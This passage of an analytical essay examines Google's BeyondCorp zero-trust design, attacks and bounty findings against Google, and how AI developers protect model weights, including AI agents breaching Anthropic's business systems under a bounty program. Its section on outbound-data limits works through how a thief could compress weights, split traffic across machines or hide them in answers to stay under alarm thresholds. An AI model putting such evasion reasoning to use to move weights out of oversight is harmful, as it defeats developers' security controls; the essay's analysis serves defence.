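Google has a commercial interest too. In 2014, Ward and Beyer said they wanted to encourage other enterprises to adopt similar designs. As the series went on, Google began to sell one. Google's *Preparing for a BeyondCorp world at your company* ends its list of steps by recommending access controls "such as Identity-Aware Proxy", a Google product. In 2020, Google listed six of the papers on the same page as a paid service, BeyondCorp Remote Access. It later replaced that service with another, and Google Cloud's *BeyondCorp Enterprise* cites the company's own experience of more than a decade as a reason to buy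 it.

The change is visible in the career of Max Saltonstall, a co-author of every paper after the first, who worked in Google's corporate engineering department in 2016 and in its cloud business by 2017. A paper that attracts customers is more likely to emphasize what went well, and the lack of incident figures is harder to excuse when the design is for sale. Yet the 2023 paper, which mentions BeyondCorp Enterprise in its conclusion, is also the one that describes lapsed funding, forgotten exceptions and a return to the VPN. Those admissions are probably more useful than the advertisements to a company planning the same move.

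## Attacks on Google and outside research into its systems after the BeyondCorp papers

In NIST's 2020 guide, Rose and colleagues suggested that attackers might respond to zero trust by targeting second factors or the systems that a company had not yet converted, but they left open how attacks would change.

Google is a good case for testing this forecast because it began its redesign around 2010 and still had unconverted systems in 2023. Most of the public evidence comes from a criminal trial and researchers Google paid to report flaws. When outsiders stole data from Google in 2025, the company disclosed the theft in only a few sentences.

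### The Salesforce theft of 2025

Salesforce hosts customer databases for other companies, including Google. On June 4, 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group warned in *The Cost of a Call* that criminals were stealing data from such databases. The criminals phoned employees and pretended to be IT support staff. They asked for passwords and second-factor codes, or talked employees into approving a program that could copy data in bulk. The program was often an altered version of Salesforce's own tool, and some callers named it "My Ticket Portal" to fit their story. In every case the researchers observed, the callers deceived an employee rather than exploiting a flaw in Salesforce.

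The same month, a similar attack affected one of Google's own Salesforce databases, which held contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses. The thieves copied data for a short time before Google cut off their access. Google disclosed the theft in a notice that it added to the warning on August 5, and described the data as basic and largely public.

Google did not explain how the thieves got in. It is not known whether an employee gave a caller a code or approved a program, or whether BeyondCorp's checks of users and devices applied to Salesforce. If an employee approved a program, those checks may have made no difference, because she could have logged in properly on her managed laptop and the program could then have fetched the data directly from Salesforce's servers. The thief in the earlier example could not get into Google's code review site without a trusted laptop,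 but a thief using an approved program would not need one.

Google Threat Intelligence Group advised other companies to accept Salesforce logins only from their own networks and VPNs. The advice is compatible with BeyondCorp, under which Google stopped trusting its internal network, because the employee still has to pass the other checks. But a network address is weak evidence of who is using the computer.

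The theft fits NIST's suggestion that attackers would try to get around second factors. It is weak evidence that zero trust made them do so, because the callers used the same methods against many other companies, and criminals had been deceiving people by phone for years.

### An employee who copied files

NIST's forecast did not cover employees who misuse their own access. According to the trial evidence described in VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Google software engineer Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology between May 2022 and April 2023, uploading them from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

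While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A system like BeyondCorp controls whether someone may open an application, but not what that person does with the contents. An engineer who opens files for his job on a managed laptop should pass every check. The copying might not have stood out either, since 2,000 pages in a year averages fewer than six a day, though Ding may have copied them in large batches.

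In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and thought the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

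On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

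If the judge's description is right, even a disorganized thief could take a large amount of information from Google, one of the first companies to adopt zero trust. Keeping that information private did not protect it from someone who worked there.

### Flaws that earned bounties

Outsiders cannot inspect Google's device inventory or access rules, but they can test anything that answers requests from the internet, and Google pays them for reporting flaws. It paid $8.7 million in 2021, according to Google's *Announcing the winners of the 2021 GCP VRP Prize* (2022). The table lists some of the findings most relevant to how Google protects its internal systems.

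| System | Year | Main weakness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal bug tracker | 2017 | No check that a user may see a given report | $15,634 for three findings |
| Cloud Deployment Manager | 2020 | Customers could call an internal test version | $164,674, including a prize |
| Demonstrations on product pages | 2021 | A program sent its credentials to an outsider's server | $10,401 for one flaw and two failed fixes |
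| Identity-Aware Proxy | 2021 | An attacker could steal a user's login token | $133,337 prize |
| Cloud integration services | 2025–26 | Exposed debugging interface and missing checks | $148,337 for three awards |

Google's employees record bugs in an internal tracker that is partly open to outsiders. In *Easy Bugs for Hard Cash*, Alex Birsan estimated that employees opened 2,000 to 3,000 reports an hour during working hours and that outsiders could see only 0.1 percent of them. He created an account with a google.com address, which outsiders are not supposed to have, and tried to log in with it. The tracker sent him to the corporate login page, where the account did not work, so Google evidently required more than a google.com address.

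Birsan had more success with the part that was open to him, where one function returned the full details of a report without checking whether the user was allowed to see it. This let him read about security flaws that Google had not yet fixed. The same mistake in the expenses program let an employee see a colleague's receipt by changing the number in a link. Google disabled the function within an hour of Birsan's report.

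In *RCE in Google Cloud Deployment Manager* (2020), Ezequiel Pereira described his work on a service that sets up computing resources for Google's cloud customers. ("RCE" stands for remote code execution, or running one's own commands on someone else's computer.) He used the service to send a request to the tracker's internal interface, but he too got back only the login page that an outsider would see.

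Pereira later found that customers could also call a version of the service meant for Google's own staff. It had undocumented settings, including one that sent requests to servers inside Google. These requests could reach the tracker's interface without going through the login page. Checking requests only at the entrance therefore gives little protection if an outsider can control a trusted service inside the network.

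One of the undocumented settings contained the abbreviation GSLB. To explain that GSLB directs traffic to internal addresses, Pereira cited Google's book on site reliability engineering, which describes how the company runs its servers. His use of this published design is traceable, and the book's explanation may have helped him see why the setting mattered. But he had found the setting by testing the service, and he still needed weeks of trial and error to make it work. Sharma (2021), in *Announcing the winners of the 2020 GCP VRP Prize*, confirmed that Pereira's requests had carried the identity of a privileged Google service.

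David Schütz, who writes as xdavidhu, explained in *Fixing the Unfixable* (2021) that demonstrations on Google's product pages sent their requests through a program that attached Google's credentials to each request and passed it on. The program was supposed to contact only approved addresses, but it interpreted some addresses differently when checking them than when using them, so he could make it send the credentials to his own server. The credentials gave him some access to four internal projects, and he could run his own code in one of them.

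According to SecurityWeek's *Researcher Awarded $10,000 for Google Cloud Platform Vulnerability*, Schütz reported the flaw in March 2021. That June he found a way around Google's fix, and in August he found an old version of the program still running without the fix. Google paid him each time. The old version resembles the unfinished work in Google's BeyondCorp migration and the old test account through which Midnight Blizzard entered Microsoft. In each case, the company had left something running that a newer safeguard did not cover.

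Sebastian Lutz found a flaw in Identity-Aware Proxy, the access product Google recommends to companies that want to follow BeyondCorp. An attacker could have sent an employee a link, stolen her login token when she opened it and used the token to reach protected applications. Because Google sells the proxy, outsiders such as Lutz could test it, which they could not do with Google's own gateway.

The security company Mitiga found that someone who already had the right permissions in a customer's account could use a misconfigured proxy to send data out of a closed environment. In June 2025, Google updated its instructions to customers but did not change the product.

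### CVE-2026-2031

*StubZero*, by Arvin Shivram, who writes as brutecat, describes the latest of these findings. An automated testing tool flagged a Google Cloud interface whose debugging functions were open to the public. One of them returned the formats of messages that Google's programs send one another, including programs for unrelated services such as YouTube. Shivram reported the problem on December 1, 2025.

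Six weeks later, he learned in an online chat that another researcher had found the same interface. Each had information the other lacked, and together they used the interface to send a request to one of Google's internal services. Google was already installing a fix, which reached all the servers an hour after they succeeded. Google paid $60,000 for the finding in January 2026.

In March, Shivram found missing permission checks in a related public product. Its records had random identifiers with 32 digits and letters, too many possibilities to guess. But the service revealed enough about how an identifier compared with other values to halve the possibilities with each request, so he could find one in 128 requests. He also made enough progress with an internal function that Google's security team confirmed the danger and asked him to stop. Google paid him $75,000 in April and another $13,337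 in May, when he reported that one of the checks was still missing. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-2031.

Shivram explained why the first finding was serious by quoting the same engineering book as Pereira, this time on how Google's programs communicate. He also linked to a paper on LOAS, the system those programs use to prove their identities to each other. He used these published designs to explain what an intruder could reach, but he got in through the exposed debugging interface, which neither text describes.

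Shivram reported that each of Google's internal services lists which callers may use which functions, so an intruder sending requests from inside could have used only some of them. This is closer to zero trust than to the castle-like perimeter security described in the first BeyondCorp paper, though the size of Google's rewards suggests that the functions an intruder could reach were still dangerous.

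### A search of 1,500 interfaces with AI

Shivram had also been using AI to search for flaws on a much larger scale. Programs use Google's services through interfaces, many of which have a machine-readable description that lists their functions and the information each one needs. In July 2025, Google removed the usual way to get these descriptions from most of its interfaces. Shivram still obtained them for more than 1,500 interfaces, according to his account in *Hacking Google with A.I. for $500,000*. He found a way around the change in some cases and also had copies he had saved earlier.

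At first, the AI stopped after a few attempts, and about 90 percent of its reports were worthless. Shivram divided the work into smaller groups of functions and required the AI to test every function in a group before finishing. Each report also had to include the actual request and response, so he could repeat the test with one click. After more than a month of adjustments, over half of the reports were correct. In less than three months of running, the system found flaws for which Google paid more than $500,000.

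Most of the flaws were ordinary mistakes. An interface for Google Voice had no access checks, so anyone could look up a customer's phone number. Some test systems used real customer data. Shivram valued the AI because it could keep checking for simple mistakes across more interfaces than a person could cover, and he did not need it to invent new kinds of attack.

The finding most relevant to BeyondCorp involved Eldar, an internal site where Google's employees request privacy reviews, such as permission to see certain logs. Google had put the site behind its access proxy, but the interface that supplied the site's data had a separate public address that outsiders could query. After Google blocked that address, outsiders could still reach the data through a test version until Shivram pointed this out. He received $26,674.

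Eldar illustrates NIST's suggestion that attackers would look for parts of a company that the new checks did not cover, although a researcher found it and nobody has reported an attack. The BeyondCorp papers would not have revealed the second address. A reader who believed the 2014 claim that the proxy handled all of Google's enterprise applications might even have been less likely to look for one.

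Shivram's results suggest that discovering an undocumented system now takes much less human work. If a skilled person needs four hours to test one interface, testing 1,500 would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, so few people would attempt it without a strong reason. An AI system can test them in months, and its builder can reuse it on another set of interfaces for little more than the cost of running the AI.

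Google's withdrawal of the descriptions had some benefit. Shivram found that the AI tested an interface much better when it had the interface's description, so someone without his saved copies and knowledge of Google would have made slower progress. But a company cannot recall a description once others have copied it, and hiding one does not repair a missing permission check. The withdrawal also slowed honest researchers, who were finding the mistakes that Google needed to fix.

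This also limits Peter Swire's argument that hiding works better when a program runs on someone else's computers and an attacker cannot test it continuously. Google's interfaces run on its own servers, but outsiders can send them requests at any time, and an AI can keep testing them without a break. Swire's argument still holds for systems that cannot be reached from the internet, such as the inventory behind BeyondCorp. An attacker would first have to break in, or take over a trusted service as Pereira did.

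### Whether attackers used the BeyondCorp papers

None of these accounts links a criminal or state attack to the BeyondCorp papers, and the known methods did not require information from them. Ding already worked at Google, and the researchers found flaws by testing interfaces that the papers do not describe. The callers who sought Salesforce data used the same deception on other companies, so their method did not depend on knowing Google's design.

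These cases are a poor sample of attacks on Google, because its prizes require researchers to publish a write-up, while intrusions that Google has not disclosed, or has not noticed, are missing.

The papers are hardest to rule out as a minor factor in the Salesforce theft, because Google has not published what the caller said or did. The 2017 paper on employees' experience of BeyondCorp mentioned that some people must contact the help desk when the proxy refuses their requests. A caller pretending to work at the help desk could have used that detail to sound more convincing, though there is no sign that anyone did.

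## What AI developers have published about their own security, 2024 to 2026

Google also develops large AI models, and the files Linwei Ding copied came from that part of its business. An AI developer's most valuable files are usually its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Producing them takes months of computing, but anyone who copies them can run the model immediately, without the developer's filters and monitoring.

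OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explained why model weights are hard to guard. They are files that a developer must decrypt and load onto its machines to answer customers, so it cannot keep them offline. OpenAI proposed six kinds of protection for the industry to develop, including chips that keep the weights encrypted until the processor needs them.

### RAND's five security levels

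In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organization RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) asked what it would take to protect model weights from theft by different kinds of attackers. They sorted attackers into five classes by the resources each could put into a single operation, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. The team assessed 38 distinct attack methods, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

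| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | One person for days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | One person for weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million | Ten people for months |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers, in a routine operation | $10 million | 100 people for a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | $1 billion | 1,000 people for years |

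Each level includes the protections of those below it. Nevo and colleagues thought that developers could not yet reach SL5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centers. It also treats researchers' productivity as a design goal, since developers are unlikely to adopt rules that halt their research.

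A security level is a judgment about which attackers would fail, so nobody can measure it directly. If a gang with a million dollars stole a developer's weights, the developer's claim to SL3 would be false. But years without a known theft would not prove the claim, because such gangs may not have tried or may have succeeded unnoticed.

The techniques and know-how that make AI systems better are also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels from weights to these insights and lists 44 methods of attack. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded machines, but its insights are spread across code, chat messages and people's memories, and a brief conversation can reveal one. RAND offered the new levels as a way to judge protection and did not prescribe a single level for every company.

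### What each developer has disclosed

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is the most detailed description of a system that a developer has published. It outlines the security architecture of the company's research supercomputers. The main components include Microsoft's Azure cloud and identity service, and Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines. An internal service called AccessManager handles access requests. Researchers need approval from more than one person to reach stored weights, and the permission can expire automatically. The research machines can send data only to internet addresses on an approved list.

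OpenAI said it also had other controls for detecting intruders, and it deliberately withheld the details. Swire drew the same distinction between a defense that intruders soon discover and a hidden camera. The product names are more useful to an attacker than the general design, because a new flaw in one of the products might give an attacker access to OpenAI. But many companies use the same products, so an attacker could have guessed most of the list. OpenAI has since begun renting computing power from additional suppliers, so the 2024 account may no longer describe all its research machines.

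The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework adds the kinds of security controls, such as independent audits, that OpenAI expects for its more dangerous models. It reveals little about how OpenAI has built these controls.

Anthropic has published more about which security controls it uses than about how they fit together. In May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are safeguards for models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It reported more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people have to authorize any access to the model weights. Employees' computers run only programs on an approved list, so malware that an employee opens by mistake should not start. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

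In the accompanying report, Anthropic acknowledged that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect. It named only a few of the 100 controls, and readers cannot tell which systems each one covers. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes the policy that followed, under which Anthropic now publishes security goals and grades its own progress toward them. Anthropic also issues risk reports every three to six months. It may remove material from these reports for legal or security reasons, and outside experts review them under certain conditions.

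Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses RAND's security levels directly in its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It recommends SL3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for one that could automate that research. The framework gives outsiders a clear promise to quote, but it contains far less about Google's actual controls than the BeyondCorp papers did about the company's access proxy.

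Meta and xAI have published less. Meta wrote in its 2025 framework that it would limit access to its most dangerous models to a small group of experts and protect them against hacking. In August 2025 xAI stated that its security could stop a motivated thief without state backing from stealing its critical model information. Neither company described the security systems behind its statement.

The leading Chinese developers release the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, as Meta has also done, so nobody needs to steal those weights. The Chinese developers still have unreleased models, training methods and customers' data to protect, and they have published little about how they do so. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments that covered protecting their data and infrastructure in general terms. The following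 month, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, containing chat histories and secret keys. Wiz found it by scanning DeepSeek's public addresses and did not need a published design.

| Developer | Level of disclosure | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outline of a system architecture | Whether the design makes sense |
| Anthropic | Goals and a partial list of controls | Whether the goals change between versions |
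| Google DeepMind | Principles, with a security level for each danger | Whether the promised level suits the model |
| Meta | Principles | Which weights it has released |
| xAI | One general claim | Almost nothing |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers | General commitments, with many weights public | The released weights, but not the company's systems |

None of these accounts gives outsiders a way to confirm that the controls exist, whereas Apple provides one for the software in Private Cloud Compute. The developers have hired outside testers, and OpenAI wrote that a security consultancy had tried to break into its research environment, but readers learn at most that a test took place.

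### How long it takes to copy a set of weights

The limit on outbound data is the most unusual of Anthropic's published controls, and its effect is easy to calculate. Weights are very large files, while a chatbot's answers are short pieces of text. A developer can therefore make the exit from its secure systems wide enough for the answers and too narrow for the weights. If a model has N weights, each takes up b bytes, and the exit passes r bits a second, copying the model takes

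t = 8Nb / r

seconds, because a byte has eight bits. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or two terabytes in all. At 100 million bits (100 megabits) a second, copying it takes 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours. A thief who can run programs next to the weights may first round each one to half a byte, which makes the stolen model slightly worse but cuts the time to 11 hours.

The delay helps only if someone is monitoring for copying. The last column of the table is based on a 10 percent chance each day that the developer's staff notice the copying, so a thief who needs d days goes unnoticed with probability 0.9ᵈ. All the figures are illustrative.

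| Limit for all outbound data | Full copy | Compressed copy | Chance of finishing the compressed copy unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 megabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Over 99% |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 95% |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | 4.6 days | 61% |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | Under 1% |

The limit has to apply to the total across all machines. If a developer allowed 10 megabits a second from each of 200 machines, a thief who controlled them all could send a two-hundredth of the compressed file from each and finish in 33 minutes.

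Limits on outgoing traffic must also leave room for customers' answers. A service that sends out five million words a second, at six bytes each, needs 240 megabits a second. A thief who disguised the weights as answers and kept to 5 percent of that traffic would finish copying them out in about four days. The strictest limits in the table are therefore impractical at the edge of a busy service, unless the developer can also check that the outgoing data is really text for customers.

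Anthropic called its network limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time, until a thief could hardly get the model weights out before being noticed. It has not published the limits or the alarm threshold. Its announcement does give a thief some hints, such as compressing the weights, sending them slowly or carrying them out on a drive. Network limits would not stop the last of these. The limits don't depend on secrecy, because they would still slow a thief who knew them. The alarm threshold is more sensitive, because a thief who knew it could keep traffic just below it.

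### What the law requires developers to publish

Most of these publications were voluntary at first. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since required large developers to publish some information about their security, but have let them withhold details.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What a large developer must publish | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | A framework that covers how it protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders | Trade secrets and details that would harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
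| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, amended in 2026; due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | A framework much like California's | Much the same |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act; enforcement of the Act's rules for these models began in August 2026 | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards |

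Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document it publishes must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The EU's AI Office can see the full framework of any company that signs the safety and security chapter of the Code. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta refused to sign the Code but must still obey the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the machines they run on.

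These rules allow roughly the approach Google took with BeyondCorp, which was to publish the mechanism and keep the current settings private. They also add legal risk to published promises. The Cyber Safety Review Board could only embarrass Microsoft with Gates's memo, whereas SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because a vague promise is hard to break, a company that publishes "we limit outbound data" takes less legal risk than one that publishes a figure, and lawyers will probably recommend the vaguer wording.

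California requires a report on unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or injury, so that part of the law would not cover a theft of the complete weights that injured no one. The EU Code is stricter. Its signatories must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including a theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

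### Anthropic's change to its insider standard

In May 2025, about a week before activating its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic changed the standard's requirements and described the change as minor. The revised policy no longer covered what Anthropic called sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who already had access to systems that process the weights or could request more access.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had not explained which systems "process" weights or how many employees could reach them. If these included every system on which researchers work directly with a model, the exception might apply to most of the technical staff. Greenblatt also criticized the timing, because lowering a requirement just before having to meet it weakens the reason for setting one.

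A reasonable argument for the change is that an employee who can already read the weights is much harder to stop than someone who has to break in, and a company that cannot stop such an employee should admit it rather than publish a standard it does not meet. How much the change matters depends on how many employees can reach these systems, which Anthropic has not disclosed. If it had 1,000 employees and 30 could reach them, the standard would still cover the other 970. If 600 could, the standard would cover only 400 and leave out the people best placed to steal the weights.

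RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal gangs, at its third security level (SL3). Anthropic's ASL-3 now requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does, though the shared number could easily lead readers to assume the two match.

Greenblatt's criticism can be traced to a published security document because it compares two versions of the policy. Anthropic keeps old versions and a list of changes online, so comparing them was much easier than comparing editions of Apple's guide, where researchers had to collect the old ones from other people. The criticism did not lead Anthropic to restore the earlier wording before activating the standard.

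### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup only months old, got into Anthropic systems, though not the ones that ASL-3 is meant to guard. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported that four former staff members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral, and that it tested Anthropic under a program that invites outsiders to look for flaws.

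In a draft report that the Washington Post reviewed, Cathedral said the agents found a way in within 12 hours, through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. It said they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on the workplace chat service Slack in which employees discussed advanced models. Cathedral argued that if weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organizations, every American company should take warning, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026).

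Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and given up. Both accounts can be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful attempt. The failed attempt is as informative about Anthropic's defenses as the successful one, but only Anthropic has reported it.

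The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) gives a fuller account of Anthropic's reply in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the systems held business contacts for some customers and partners, along with basic account records. It denied that Cathedral had accessed customers' conversations, the code of its AI systems or any model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It also said that it switched off the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed a fix, and that it found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

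The companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the program's rules and failing to disclose everything it did inside. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible. It sells security services and has contracts with three federal agencies, so it benefits from an alarming result, just as Anthropic benefits from a mild one. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Washington Post's invitation. He concluded that Cathedral had found a significant problem shared by every company that connects outside software to its systems, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

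The intrusion is weak evidence about how well ASL-3 works. Anthropic promised to protect its weights and says it did, but nobody has reported whether the agents tried to reach them or how far they got. The intrusion is more troubling for the kind of secrets discussed in RAND's second report. Slack messages about advanced models are likely to contain algorithmic insights, which a standard written for weights does not cover.

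The only known link between Cathedral's work and anything Anthropic had published is the program that invited outsiders to test Anthropic's security. Its rules gave Cathedral permission to look for flaws, much as McKinsey's policy on reporting flaws may have attracted CodeWall's agent. Nothing connects Cathedral's route to the ASL-3 documents, which do not describe the sales and personnel software. Neither Anthropic nor Cathedral has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders cannot check where Cathedral learned of them.

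Another public hint came from a former employee who, according to 凤凰网, had resigned from Anthropic the month before and openly criticized it for relying on conventional commercial software, mentioning Slack. Cathedral could have read the criticism, but there is no evidence that it guided the search, and an attacker could guess anyway that a large company uses such software.

### The recording device at OpenAI

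On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on October 9. According to the criminal complaint, as reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), the room had no camera when someone planted the device, but other cameras showed the engineer near the room, which he was not authorized to use, nearly a dozen times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera there, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. Staff also allegedly found a similar device in a bag he had left in another room.

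He is charged with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the officials believe he wanted to capture sensitive talk about the company's technology. The complaint does not explain what he meant to do with the recordings. OpenAI dismissed him and found no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customers' data.

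If the allegations are true, the planning relied on information from inside the company. The complaint describes repeated queries through a productivity tool about OpenAI's buildings and the capacity and booking times of its meeting rooms. OpenAI's 2024 account is about computers and contains nothing that would help someone choose a meeting room. Requiring approval from several people and keeping a list of permitted internet addresses also would not stop someone from recording a conversation with a microphone.

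RAND had warned in July, ten weeks before OpenAI found the device, that a conversation alone could give away an insight. The timing alone does not suggest a connection between the warning and the device, since spies have hidden microphones in offices for a century. The public learned about the device from the complaint and about the Cathedral intrusion from a newspaper. SB 53's rule on access to weights did not require the companies to report either incident because, by their accounts, nobody had accessed the weights and nobody was hurt.

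## Whether the four company cases are a fair guide for AI developers

AI developers deciding how much to publish can look to Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Google as precedents. The argument from precedent runs as follows:

1. Capable attackers will learn how a company's defenses work whether or not the company publishes them.
2. Publication lets outsiders correct mistakes and lets other firms adopt common standards.
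3. Nobody has traced a serious attack on the four companies to what they published.
4. AI developers resemble these companies closely enough for the same to hold.
5. Therefore, AI developers should publish their security architectures.

The conclusion is too broad, because none of the four companies published everything. Google explained how its access proxy applies rules but kept the rules secret. At most, the companies' experience supports publishing the kinds of detail they published.

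### What the record supports

Storm-0558 opened Microsoft's internal documents in 2021, so a state group can evidently obtain a design that a company has kept private. But it had to break in first, and staff may notice an intruder searching for documents, a risk that attackers avoid when they can read a published paper. Publication also gives the design to criminal gangs that would never have obtained the internal version, and Anthropic designed its current protections mainly to stop attackers of roughly that kind. Publication may therefore be most useful to the attackers a developer has the best chance of stopping.

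One reply is that a defense was poor if it fails once a gang has read about it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, apply this thinking to red teams, the specialists who attack a company's systems at its request, and recommend that the most demanding ones start with insider credentials and full knowledge of the system. That is sound advice, but preparing for attackers who know the design is different from giving it to them. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, agree with Shannon that hiding a design can help but that nobody should depend on it, and add that secrecy tends to leave designs weaker. The likelihood that attackers will learn a design is a good reason to build defenses that work without secrecy, but only a weak reason to publish the design.

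The promised benefits can also be disputed. Thousands of companies could use BeyondCorp, and Google could not have briefed each of them. Only a handful of companies hold model weights that a state would try hard to steal, so they could exchange designs privately. Under Swire's model, private sharing is better when defenders know one another. However, cloud providers, chip makers and new AI companies need the same knowledge, and nobody can list in advance everyone who will need it. Google, for example, had not selected the federal officials who took its ideas to NIST.

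The absence of traced attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. Gekker and colleagues warn that the public sees only a fraction of real attacks, particularly on targets as valuable as AI developers. Suppose the four companies suffered 20 serious attacks, each with a 10 percent chance of having drawn on a published document, and investigators could prove the link in only 5 percent of such cases. The chance that they would trace none is

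(1 − 0.1 × 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.90

A clean record, with no attacks traced to publication, would therefore be 90 percent likely even though publication had helped with about two of the attacks. If investigators could prove half of the links, that chance would fall to 36 percent, and a clean record would be stronger evidence that publication had not helped attackers.

Investigators know the decisive step in many of the attacks, such as a guessed password or an employee who abused his own access, and the published documents did not supply it. This is stronger evidence than a lack of reports that the documents helped attackers. In other cases, including the theft of Microsoft's signing key and the use of hidden hardware registers in Operation Triangulation, nobody knows how the attackers learned what they needed.

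### Stolen weights cannot be recalled

The argument depends mostly on whether AI developers are similar enough to the four companies. The most obvious difference is that Microsoft could fix SharePoint again after its first fix failed, whereas a developer cannot retrieve a copied model. Gekker and colleagues add that a thief could remove a model's safeguards with relatively few training examples and distribute the modified model.

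Hall, Mundahl and Park mention Sam Marks's related suggestion that AI might be better compared with biosecurity than with computer security, because flaws in AI, like those in biosecurity, are hard to fix. The comparison fits a stolen model better than the network around it, which is mostly ordinary software that a developer can repair. Some losses at the four companies were also permanent. Microsoft, for example, could not recall the emails that Storm-0558 took.

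When a loss is irreversible, an undiscovered flaw does more harm, and so does a theft that publication makes possible. Irreversibility alone therefore does not favor secrecy, but it makes the order of events more important. Suppose a developer faces a 4 percent annual chance of theft. After publication, the chance rises to 5.5 percent for two years while attackers exploit what they have read, then falls to 2.5 percent as the developer repairs the flaws that readers report.

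| Period | Chance of at least one theft without publication | With publication |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 7.8% | 10.7% |
| All five years | 18.5% | 17.2% |

With these invented figures, publication is the better choice over five years. But if the current model is the one most worth stealing, the developer will care more about the first two years, and repairs in the third year will protect only later models. A private review before publication could find some of the flaws without the early increase in risk.

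### States as the expected attackers

State intelligence services were among the attackers in these cases. Chinese intruders prompted Google's redesign, and groups working for China and Russia broke into Microsoft. AI developers differ from the four companies mainly in how far they are from being able to resist such attackers. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at about the third of RAND's five security levels.

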